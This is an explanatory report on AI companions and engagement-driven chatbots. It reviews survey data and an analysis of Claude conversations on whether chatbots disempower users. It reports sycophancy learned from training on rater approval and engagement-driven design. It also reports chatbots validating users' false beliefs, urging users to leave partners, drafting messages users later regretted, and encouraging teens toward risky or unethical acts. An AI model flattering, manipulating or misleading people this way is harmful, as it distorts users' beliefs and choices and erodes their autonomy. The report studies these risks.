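# AI companions and engagement-driven chatbots: whether people feel disempowered, and how users, families and communities respond

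## What are AI companions and engagement-driven chatbots, and when does one disempower its user?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, partner or confidant. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) starts its history of chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which generate new replies from patterns in huge amounts of text, and they can keep up a conversation about a bad day for as long as the person likes.

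### Companion apps and general assistants

Some companies sell companionship outright. Replika offers its users a customisable partner or friend, and Character.AI lets people create characters and chat with them. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes these products as chatbots that users shape into partner-like avatars and that companies market for friendship, emotional support and romance. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that Character.AI is bankrupt and waiting for a court to approve its sale, but still has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it.

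Other people confide in a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They seem to be a much larger group. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as companion users. Of those, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, 64% had used Gemini and only 8% had used Character.AI.

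The 27% includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement. Only a fifth of that group had turned to a chatbot when lonely. That is about 5% of internet-using adults, close to the 4% of US adults who told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for companionship (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same poll, 10% said they use them for emotional support or advice. The 83% includes people who asked ChatGPT for research help and confided in something else. The Elon researchers also screened first for users of assistants like ChatGPT, so they may have excluded people who use only Replika. Still, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) surveyed 110 companion platforms for *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* and also concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools currently dominate.

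General-purpose chatbots now matter more, partly because of the number of people who use them and partly because people form relationships with them without meaning to. People who download Replika expect a companion. As a Replika user called Kay put it in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), "We're lonely, not stupid." A person who opened ChatGPT for help with a cover letter made no such choice. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people unintentionally formed relationships with a chatbot they were using to get work done. People also use companion apps for things other than companionship. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which studied users of both ChatGPT and Replika, describes overlapping uses of the two products.

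Lawmakers have trouble defining AI companions. The CHAT Act, a bill before the US Congress, would define a companion chatbot as one whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. On a plain reading, that definition excludes ChatGPT, even if many people confide in it.

### Training on approval

Why would a tool for any task be good at comforting people? Much of the answer lies in how developers train it.

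Developers begin with a model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It can continue any text, but it has no particular tendency to give answers that people find useful. So the developers collect human judgments, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same message and asking which is better. Because asking a person about every answer would take far too long, they train a second model, the *preference model*, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a conversation and a possible answer and outputs a score. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B, training raises A's score relative to B's. In the last step, the chatbot produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

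A woman who is wondering whether to leave her husband might describe their last three quarrels to a chatbot and ask whether he is manipulative. The chatbot could warmly agree, or it could point out that it has heard only her side. Raters judge such answers on the spot, without learning what happens to the marriage. If they prefer the warm answer somewhat more often, the preference model will score answers like it higher, and the chatbot will learn to give more of them.

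This can produce *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that most collections of human preferences record what people like in the short term, so training on them can miss what serves people in the long term. Human feedback is still a central part of training, but developers now also use examples that models generate from written principles. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared.

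Besides training, memory, personas and unprompted messages may also affect how attached users become to a chatbot. Memory lets a chatbot ask on Thursday how Tuesday's argument ended, and users lose that shared history if they move to a rival product. A persona gives all the replies one name and manner, so the chatbot seems more like a person than a search tool. Memory and personas are standard in companion apps, along with human-like avatars, according to Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025), but users of general assistants improvise them: 19% of the companion users in the Elon survey had given their bot a name and 16% had customised its personality. Unprompted messages offer users conversations they weren't looking for. How much each feature contributes to attachment is unclear, and Shimabukuro (2026), reviewing the Elon survey, regrets that it asked so little about them.

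### Attention by design and attention as a by-product

Some products are designed to hold attention. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), researchers recorded and annotated the interfaces of five popular companion apps. They found substantial use of "dark patterns" (design tricks that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make) and gamification (rewards and similar devices borrowed from games). The Stanford researcher Dora Zhao, quoted by Shimabukuro, says, "These AI companions are designed to promote engagement."

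A chatbot can also hold attention without any of this. The woman with the difficult marriage may come back every night simply because the replies are kind, quick and on her side. Raters liked kind answers during training, and users return for them. The term *engagement-driven* also covers such a chatbot if its training in effect rewards long or frequent use, whether or not the company intended that.

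The difference matters mostly for remedies. A company can quickly remove a reward scheme or switch off notifications, but if the pull comes from the replies themselves, it has to change what the training rewards, and people may like the resulting chatbot less. In the Elon survey, 27% said their bot at times wants to keep them talking, and 35% said it at times agrees with them too much. Either kind of product could give either impression, so users' impressions can't settle which kind they are using.

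### Three ways to lose one's bearings

Heavy use is not yet disempowerment, and neither is fondness for a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues offer a definition that says what more it takes. They call it *situational disempowerment*, because it concerns how a person fares within a given situation and not how much money, freedom or power the person has. A person is in this state to the extent that:

1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
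2. the person's value judgments are not true to the person's own values;
3. the person's actions, or actions taken on the person's behalf, go against those values.

A conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions. Anthropic's example is a couple going through a rough patch, which we can explain using the woman described earlier.

Start with beliefs. She asks whether her husband is manipulative, and the chatbot replies that he plainly is. If he isn't, she now understands her own marriage less well than she did an hour ago. (Repeated over weeks, with each side building on the other's last message, this can grow into a delusional spiral.)

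Now suppose she is right that her husband is moody and bad at apologising. She has always cared most about loyalty through bad years. But she keeps reading in the chatbot's replies that protecting herself comes first, and she begins to judge the marriage by that standard without ever having decided that loyalty matters less to her than she thought. Her judgment of the marriage then isn't really her own, even though her beliefs about him are accurate.

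Or suppose her beliefs and values are both intact. She wants to have one more honest talk with him, but she is tired, so she asks the chatbot to write the message and sends it unchanged. It reads like an ultimatum, which she would not have given in her own words, and he moves out.

Whether the chatbot disempowers her does not depend on whether she leaves her husband. If he is abusive and she has been making excuses for him, a chatbot that helps her see it has made her beliefs more accurate, and a message she could not have written alone may be exactly what she wanted to send. Nearly the same conversation could disempower a woman whose situation was different.

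### Deference, lost skills and changed habits

Deference can look like disempowerment and still fall outside the definition. Sharma and colleagues point out that children rightly defer to parents, and that some adults choose relationships in which someone else has authority over them. Deference is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, judgments that aren't the person's own, or actions that go against their values. The woman may take the chatbot's advice on how to find a marriage counsellor without being harmed.

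Losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower someone. A person who navigates by GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still get where she wants to go. It would be different if she could no longer raise a hard subject with her husband without a chatbot's script, because that skill is part of how she acts on her values. A change in behaviour is even weaker evidence of disempowerment, since nearly all technology changes behaviour and most of it is meant to.

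Bengio and colleagues use a broader notion, *autonomy*, meaning a capacity for self-rule. It requires values of one's own (authenticity), the freedom and ability to act on them (agency), and the competence that both depend on (understanding, planning and self-control). On that view, a decline in a person's powers of judgment is a worry as soon as it begins. Sharma and colleagues look at outcomes, so they see a problem only once a belief, a judgment or an action has gone wrong. They chose this narrower notion because it is easier to apply to a single conversation, but it is bound to miss slow losses, which are a large part of what people fear from a companion they talk to every day.

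### Can an outsider tell?

The word "own" is a problem in this definition because it is unclear who should decide which values are the woman's own. People change their minds about what matters by talking to others, and nobody calls a frank sister a threat to autonomy. The chatbot may have talked the woman out of loyalty, or she may have been ready to give it up and needed somebody to say so. A researcher with a transcript knows far less about her than her sister does, and a researcher who overrules her account of herself comes uncomfortably close to causing the harm the definition describes.

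Sharma and colleagues accept that a transcript rarely reveals a person's authentic values, so they measure something weaker. They call it *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could disempower the user, whether or not they did. They compare it to a doctor's appointment. Because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, every appointment has this potential, but whether it leads to harm depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, a conversation in which the woman lets the chatbot judge her marriage has disempowerment potential even if the judgment happens to suit her. Severe cases of each of the three kinds occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

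They also looked for signs that potential disempowerment had become actual disempowerment. For actions, the main sign was regret. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me". This answers much of the objection, because the users themselves, rather than the researchers, said the actions were not their own.

Regret is a tolerable test of disempowerment for actions but a poor one for beliefs, since a person who has come to believe something false has nothing to regret until they realize it. Most of the users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs went on believing them. The researchers found no confirmed cases involving value judgments, which may mean that there were few or that people don't notice. People also regret good decisions. A woman who has left an abusive husband, for example, may spend months wishing she hadn't. Disempowerment potential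 includes a great deal of deference that the definition excuses, so it is a reasonable measure of risk but not a count of people harmed.

### Steering alone and steering together

*Individual steering* is what one user does to shape or preserve a chatbot's behaviour. In the Elon survey, 28% of companion users had given their bot instructions on how to treat and respond to them. Sharma and colleagues describe users who kept "memory files" so that a beloved character would stay the same between sessions. A user can steer a chatbot towards honesty, by asking for objections, or towards flattery.

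*Collective steering* is an organised attempt by users, families or the public to change how chatbots behave or how people use them. In December 2025, for example, a large group of US state Attorneys General wrote to thirteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Replika and Character.AI's maker, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. According to the Connecticut Attorney General, they wanted safeguards such as safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings.

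A user who has spent a year getting a companion just right wants it left alone, but a successful campaign may change it overnight. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) recounts that Character.AI announced restrictions on users under 18, including a ban on open-ended chats, after the mother of a 14-year-old who had died brought a wrongful-death suit. *Teens are saying tearful goodbyes to their AI companions* (Wells, 2025) describes one user's sadness, outrage and bewilderment at the news that she would lose her collection of chatbots.

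By the definition above, that user may not have been disempowered. She may have understood what was happening and known what she valued, but it was no longer available to her. Still, it would be strange to tell her that she had lost no control over her life. What people feel they have lost can differ from what a researcher would count as a loss.

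## Do people feel disempowered, and do they see it in those around them?

In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University surveyed 1,000 people who use chatbots for company or advice. Of these, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, and 16% said they often or sometimes feel worse. Pollsters have rarely asked whether users also feel less in control of their lives, so less is known about that. They have asked about flattery, pressure and confusion, and about changes in friends, partners and children, and the answers to those questions are less positive.

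### How users describe their own conversations

The 1,000 people represent the 27% of adult internet users whom the survey classed as companion users, including casual ones. In the Elon survey, 45% called AI just a tool, like a search engine or calculator, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. People who use chatbots every day are the most positive, and 42% of them often feel better afterwards, compared with 17% of those who use chatbots a few times a week or a month. Daily use may help them. But many people whom chatbots annoyed or upset probably also use them less now, and a survey of current users will tend to miss those who quit.

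The researchers also asked "Does AI ever seem to..." and let people tick as many endings as they liked.

| "Does AI ever seem to..." | Share of companion users |
|---|---|
| agree with you too much | 35% |
| want to keep you talking | 27% |
| be more reliable or supportive than friends or family | 20% |
| make you feel less in touch with reality | 15% |
| make you feel lonely | 7% |
| discourage you from talking with others | 6% |
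| hurt your feelings | 4% |
| none of these | 38% |

Because the question includes the word "ever", a woman who dismissed one gushing reply last year counts the same as a woman who gets them every night. Someone who says her bot agrees with her too much has also noticed the flattery, so she can discount it. The people flattery misleads most are probably among the 65% who didn't choose that answer.

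The 15% who feel less in touch with reality come closest to the first kind of situational disempowerment, which is having inaccurate beliefs. The questionnaire had no follow-up question about what they meant, which could be anything from losing track of an evening to believing in a conspiracy. The share hardly varies with use. It is 16% among daily users, 14% among those who use chatbots a few times a week or a month, and 15% among those who use them a few times a year. If frequent use steadily made people lose touch with reality, and they noticed, the share should be higher among frequent users. But this effect could be hidden, because people who notice may cut back and those most affected may not notice.

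Verasight surveyed 504 US adults for *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), asking how chatbots had affected their sense of connection to others. Of these, 47% reported no change, 16% said their sense of connection had got worse, 10% said it had got better, and the rest had never used a chatbot. These results are gloomier than the 77%, but they don't contradict it. Verasight asked a different question, and asked it of all adults, not only those who talk to AI about personal matters. A person can also feel better after every conversation while gradually seeing less of her friends.

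### Questions that come close to control

Three statements in the Elon survey describe something like a loss of control. Among companion users, 24% agreed that they feel pressure to respond in certain ways when talking to AI, 26% that they sometimes say things because they think AI expects it, and 23% that they sometimes feel disconnected from who they really are. A majority disagreed with each statement.

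These answers vary with frequency of use. Among daily users, 41% sometimes say what they think AI expects, compared with 19% of those who use it a few times a week or a month. For feeling disconnected from oneself, the figures are 30% and 19%. But daily users are also more likely to say they can be their real selves with AI (78% against 59%), which makes it harder to conclude that heavy use wears people down. Some people may feel both at different times. Daily users may also be more willing to agree with statements about AI, in which case part of the difference would be unrelated to control.

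Another statement is relevant to the second kind of disempowerment, in which people's value judgments are not their own. Only 59% agreed that their conversations with chatbots reflect their real values and beliefs, and 15% disagreed. But disagreement was highest (31%) among people who use chatbots a few times a year and lowest (10%) among daily users. The occasional users who disagreed probably meant that their values never came up in conversations about things like recipes.

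The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which surveys people around the world about AI, asked the most direct question about control. In its *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 61.3% of users say they have complete control, or a lot of it, over the direction and tone of a chatbot conversation, while nearly one in ten say they have little or none. This is somewhat reassuring, but controlling a conversation is different from controlling one's life. For example, a man who suspects his neighbours of spying on him could truthfully report complete control because he can steer every conversation towards them and get the replies he was hoping for.

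Some users worry about their own habits. In the Elon survey, 20% had asked AI to help them judge whether they were using AI in a healthy or a dependent way, though the AI may tend to agree with them.

None of these surveys asked people whether using a chatbot had left them feeling less in control of their lives, or whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice and later regretted it. Such regret is the best sign so far that someone has actually been disempowered. The surveys did ask related questions, and a clear majority of people said they feel fine, while between a seventh and a quarter reported some difficulty.

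### What people see in friends and partners

CIP also asked people about others through its Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds in 2025. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, which sums up the year, reports that one in seven people have a friend who shows "reality-distorting experiences" from using AI. This figure does not cover all 6,000 participants or all their acquaintances.

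The figure comes from the seventh round, which had two samples of just over 1,000 people each. CIP reports that 13.7% of respondents in that round had observed reality-distorting effects from AI in a close friend or partner, though its post paraphrases the question instead of quoting it. When CIP also counted family members, co-workers, casual acquaintances and online contacts, nearly 60% knew someone who had shared or shown signs of a deeply concerning experience related to chatbots.

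We can estimate the share of people affected from an answer like one in seven if we assume that everyone knows *n* people well enough to notice the effect and that people are affected independently. If AI has had this effect on a share *p* of all people, the chance that none of a person's *n* contacts is affected is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the share of people who know at least one affected person is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that share is one seventh, then *p* = 1 − (6/7)^(1/*n*).

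If one in seven people know someone who is affected, then about 0.3% of people are affected, assuming 50 acquaintances each, or about 0.1%, assuming 150. So the one-in-seven figure can make the problem sound much more common than it is.

But few people have 50 close friends. In the Elon survey, companion users reported a median of three to five close relationships, including family. With five, the same calculation gives about 3%, ten times the estimate for 50 acquaintances.

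| Whom people had in mind | Share who know a case | Contacts each | Implied share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances | 1 in 7 | 150 | 0.1% |
| Acquaintances | 1 in 7 | 50 | 0.3% |
| Close friends and partners | 1 in 7 | 5 | 3% |
| Anyone, including online contacts | about 60% | 150 | 0.6% |

The last two rows use answers from the same round, but they are inconsistent. If 3% of people were affected and everyone had 150 contacts, about 99% of respondents should have known of a case in their wider circle. Only about 60% did, even though the question about their wider circle covered any deeply concerning experience, not just a distorted sense of reality.

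At least one assumption must be wrong, and probably both are. The number of contacts is a guess, and it should count only people someone knows well enough to notice a change in. A wife sees what her husband types at midnight, unlike a colleague who sees him in meetings. If people notice only one in three cases among their acquaintances, the true rate is about three times the calculated rate.

The assumption that cases are independent is no safer, because friends recommend apps to each other and share interests, so cases probably cluster. Several cases in one circle of friends still produce only one "yes" from each person who knows them, so clustering makes the true rate higher than the formula's estimate. On the other hand, the formula treats every report as correct. If one respondent in ten described a friend's new enthusiasm for ChatGPT as reality-distorting, those mistakes would account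 for most of the 13.7%.

Users' reports about themselves provide a rough check on what people report seeing in others. In the Elon survey, 15% of companion users said they felt less in touch with reality at times. Companion users are 27% of adult internet users, so that is about 4% of adult internet users, close to the 3% implied by what people see in close friends and partners. The questions and populations differ, and the agreement may be luck, but the second-hand reports don't look wildly inflated compared with the first-hand ones.

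Both figures are far above OpenAI's estimate, cited by CIP, that 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Part of the gap comes from timing, since a friend can report something that happened months ago. But 3% is still about forty times 0.07%, so most of what people have in mind when answering these questions must be much milder than psychosis.

### Teenagers and their parents

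Estimates of how many teenagers confide in chatbots depend heavily on who runs the survey and how they ask. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought help from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

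At the top end, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The last category is broad enough to include the 15-year-old who told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to the JED Foundation's *JED releases preliminary research on how teens are using artificial intelligence* (2026), so they aren't a national sample.

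The strongest figures on control come from a survey of nearly 3,500 teenagers covered in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Lure U.S. Teens With Fun, Romance and Hidden Dangers* (2026). Of these, 23% said they had felt manipulated or pressured by AI, 19% said it had encouraged them to do something unethical or illegal, and 15% said it had encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm. The headline figure, that 47% had at least one potentially harmful experience, also includes less serious ones, such as a chatbot asking for personal information that a teenager would rather not give. The article doesn't give the number of teenagers who acted on the encouragement.

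Few teenagers seem to be enthralled by AI. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Among teenagers who had used AI, only 11% said they enjoy it a lot. When asked to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4% of young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. The institute suggests that young people may see AI as a tool, which people don't expect to love, or may have mixed feelings about using it. The survey is evidence against widespread infatuation, but not against serious dependence in a small group, which an average would hide.

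About three in ten parents weren't sure whether their teenager uses chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026). 51% said their teenager does, while 64% of teenagers said they use them. Only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their child getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and this was the only use on Pew's list that a majority of parents rejected.

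In a newer survey, the Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026), 51% of teenage users say they use chatbots daily, and 51% of parents say the same of their teenagers. This is weak evidence that parents have become more aware of their teenagers' chatbot use, because the institute surveyed only parents of teenagers who use chatbots. Parents who don't know that their child uses one presumably didn't qualify, and the gap in Pew's survey came from those parents. Matching percentages also don't prove that each parent is right about their own child.

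In the same survey, 84% of teenagers said they would be okay with a parent checking their chatbot history. But in the study of 12- to 21-year-olds in HealthDay, 63% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for history essays has little to hide. Young people keep to themselves the conversations that would worry a parent most, so general openness between parents and teenagers is weak evidence that parents know about them.

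Even a parent who knows everything about a child's chatbot use might misread it, because in some families the child lacked support before turning to the chatbot. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* covers more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Of those who used AI for their mental health, 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people whose caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, and those who didn't know they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to use AI for their mental health.

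The same problem affects the finding that students who use AI when distressed report worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. The lead researcher told NPR that the data can't show whether AI use contributes to distress or distressed students turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary data from other researchers suggest both may be true. These surveys didn't include a question for parents about whether a chatbot had changed life at home, for example by replacing conversations their child used to have with them.

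### Milder for oneself than for others

People judge chatbots more harshly when someone else is using them. In CIP's Global Dialogues, 67% of respondents use AI for emotional support at least once a month, but 87.4% fear that children will become emotionally dependent on it, and 73.1% would actively discourage children from becoming attached to it. Parents are more likely than non-parents to use AI companions (54.5% versus 42.2%).

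When asked about a crisis in which a friend was at risk, 30.1% of respondents in the seventh round wanted a human to review the conversation and reach out. If they themselves were at risk, the most popular choice was a simple referral to a crisis hotline, and 12.9% thought the company should do nothing, to protect their privacy. Companion users in the Elon survey also answered differently about themselves than about others. Only 7% say AI at times makes them feel lonely, but a majority expect it to increase isolation and loneliness in society.

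Communication researchers have long called this pattern the third-person effect, in which people tend to think that media influence others more than themselves. It would explain a lot here, but people who think this way are not necessarily wrong. Children have less experience to judge by. And if 7% of a very large group become lonelier, society may become lonelier even though most users correctly say they are fine.

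People also worry more about some groups than others. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that only 12.6% thought the risks of an AI companion for a lonely older person generally outweigh the benefits, while nearly a third said it depends entirely on the individual. Respondents apparently consider what support the person would otherwise have and assume that a child has better options than a lonely older person, which is wrong for children who have no one to confide in.

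There is very little evidence about whole communities, and no survey here asked people whether their neighbourhood, congregation or school had lost control of anything because of chatbots. In the Global Dialogues, 53% expect AI to improve community well-being and 23% expect AI to worsen it, but these are forecasts about AI in general. Agreement on a question about AI's effect on personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America, the widest split on any question in those rounds. The regional figures are uncertain, however, because each round surveyed about 1,000 people across 70 countries, or around 15 per country.

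### From feeling to fact

Even if everyone reported their feelings honestly, we would not know how many people chatbots disempower, because people can be disempowered without feeling it or feel disempowered when they are not.

People can lose track of what is true while feeling better than before. In the seventh round of the Global Dialogues, 44.5% said that AI makes them more certain of their important beliefs, and only 4.8% said it makes them doubt those beliefs. For social media, 38.5% said it makes them more certain and 13.9% said it makes them doubt. More certainty is welcome if the belief is true, but someone who has spent a month building a false theory with a chatbot will probably feel that they are finally seeing clearly, and may tick "better", "confident" and "complete control" on a questionnaire.

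CIP has some evidence that people like him are also hard for others to spot. In one sample, people who scored higher on a standard inventory of delusional thinking, designed for the general population, were more likely to hide how much they use AI from family and therapists. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They were also more likely to say that losing access to AI would be unbearable (0.32). These correlations are only moderate, and a high score is not a diagnosis. High scorers were also more likely to feel patronised by AI and suspicious of its support, so some of them seem to distrust the chatbot but still want it.

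Observers also mistake harmless use for disempowerment. At a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned against "moral panic" and argued that past debates about media often overstated the harms. A husband who finds that his wife talks to a chatbot for an hour every night may conclude that something is badly wrong, when she is rehearsing how to ask for a raise. He is more likely to think so if he has just read a newspaper story about "AI psychosis".

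Thierer's warning is a good reason not to treat the 13.7% as a count of victims, but it is weak grounds for dismissing the figure, since earlier panics about other media are little guide to a product that replies to its users and often agrees with them. Friends and relatives are also better placed to spot false beliefs. They can check whether the neighbours are spying, while the believer feels no loss that he could report. Users are better placed to judge changes in their own values, because a sister who dislikes a woman's new priorities can't know whether the woman would endorse them on reflection. It would make sense, then, to give more weight to second-hand reports about false beliefs and to first-hand reports about values. That would require asking users and the people closest to them about the same conversations, which none of these surveys did.

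## How often do real conversations carry the risk, and why do users like those conversations?

Surveys can only record what people notice and are willing to report. Sharma and colleagues instead examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they could disempower users. Severe cases were rare, but users rated the risky conversations higher than the rest, so training a chatbot on user ratings could encourage more of them.

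### From conversations to ratings

The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models, rather than people, read the conversations.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations that clearly had nothing to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers didn't think a chatbot should empower someone to do harm. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

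A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measure disempowerment potential, one each for beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four measure *amplifying factors*, which the researchers expected to accompany higher potential: vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority.

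On the scale for beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild. Repeatedly telling a user that their distractibility and forgetfulness are core symptoms of ADHD is moderate. If a user suspects their husband of poisoning them, and Claude treats the suspicion as well founded for forty messages without trying to check it, that is severe. Opus also had to consider how much was at stake, how confident Claude sounded and whether the user pushed back.

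If the potential was at least moderate, Opus looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret. It also wrote short descriptions of how Claude and the user had behaved. An algorithm then grouped similar descriptions by converting each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The researchers read summaries of these groups, so they could describe typical conversations without reading individual ones.

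### How common the risk was

Anthropic gives the results as rounded odds per conversation.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for value judgments not one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for actions against one's values | 1 in 50 | 1 in 115 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

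The most common severe risk was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe cases of treating Claude as an authority in 1 in 3,900.

Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, which occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Opus found at least moderate potential for false beliefs in about 7,200 conversations, for borrowed value judgments in about 7,900, and for actions against the user's values in about 13,200. Between 0.9% and 1.9% of all conversations carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, depending on how much these groups overlap. Counting only severe cases therefore underestimates how often people let Claude make a personal decision for them.

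The risk varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with roughly 5% of those about health and 5% of those about society and culture. In software development, which accounts for about 40% of Claude's traffic, the rate was below 1%. The overall rate is therefore low partly because so many people use Claude to write code. A companion app whose users talk mostly about their relationships could have a much higher rate even if it replied exactly as Claude does. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between products because chatbots behave differently and attract different people.

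In the summaries, when the risk was to value judgments, users typically asked "am I wrong?" about a quarrel. Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave, and users rarely objected. When the risk was to actions, Claude often wrote users' messages to people they were courting. In one group of conversations it did this over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending each message.

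Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer still. Opus found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018% (about 270). Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, about one in ten showed signs of actual harm to beliefs and about one in fifty to actions. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

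### How far to trust the rates

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy because there are only four. A rater who always answered "moderate" would be within one level of every mild, moderate and severe case.

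False alarms are a bigger concern for rare events. Opus rated the potential for false beliefs as severe in about 1,140 conversations, which is 0.076% of the sample but about 1% of the conversations it rated. If Opus wrongly rated one in a hundred harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone could produce the whole figure, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

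The rates are therefore rough, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim high precision for them. The patterns may be more reliable. Both disempowerment potential and the share of risky conversations with signs of actual harm generally rose with each amplifying factor. But the same model, Opus, rated all of these from the same text. If Opus tends to flag problems in emotional conversations, it may have flagged both vulnerability and disempowerment where a person would have found neither.

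### From conversations to people

A low rate per conversation can mean a much higher rate per person. Suppose that each conversation has a 0.076% chance of severe potential for false beliefs, independently of the others. By the formula used earlier for acquaintances, about 32% of people who have 500 conversations a year, or about ten a week, would have at least one severe conversation that year (1 − (1 − 0.00076)^500).

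That is very unlikely to be true, because the conversations are not independent. Someone who only debugs code with Claude may never have a severe conversation, while someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him may have one every night. Anthropic reports that the risky patterns most often involve users who actively and repeatedly ask for guidance on emotionally charged decisions, which also suggests that cases cluster among certain users.

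At a rate of 0.076%, a user who has 500 conversations will have an average of 0.38 severe ones. The share of users affected is 0.38 divided by the average number of severe conversations per affected user.

| Severe conversations per affected user in a year | Share of users affected |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (independent conversations) | 32% |
| 5 | 7.6% |
| 20 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

The same data could thus reflect a mild problem for many people or a grave problem for a few. If a third of users were each misled about once a year, improving replies in general would help most. If one user in 250 had a hundred such conversations, identifying that person would be more useful. The study can't distinguish these cases because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, and they did not follow users across conversations.

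Even a very small share of conversations can involve a large number of people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for false beliefs and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied trends with conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which it keeps for longer. They analysed 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August and then fell somewhat.

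The timing suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May, contributed to the increase. But the rates rose over several months, and a change in the model alone should have raised them almost immediately. The share of personal conversations also rose as the share of coding ones fell, which explains some of the increase but not all of it, because the rates rose within personal topics too.

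Users may also have changed. The proportion who seemed vulnerable rose more than any other amplifying factor. Perhaps more vulnerable people started using Claude or rating it, or the same people became more willing to tell it about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives got worse at that rate.

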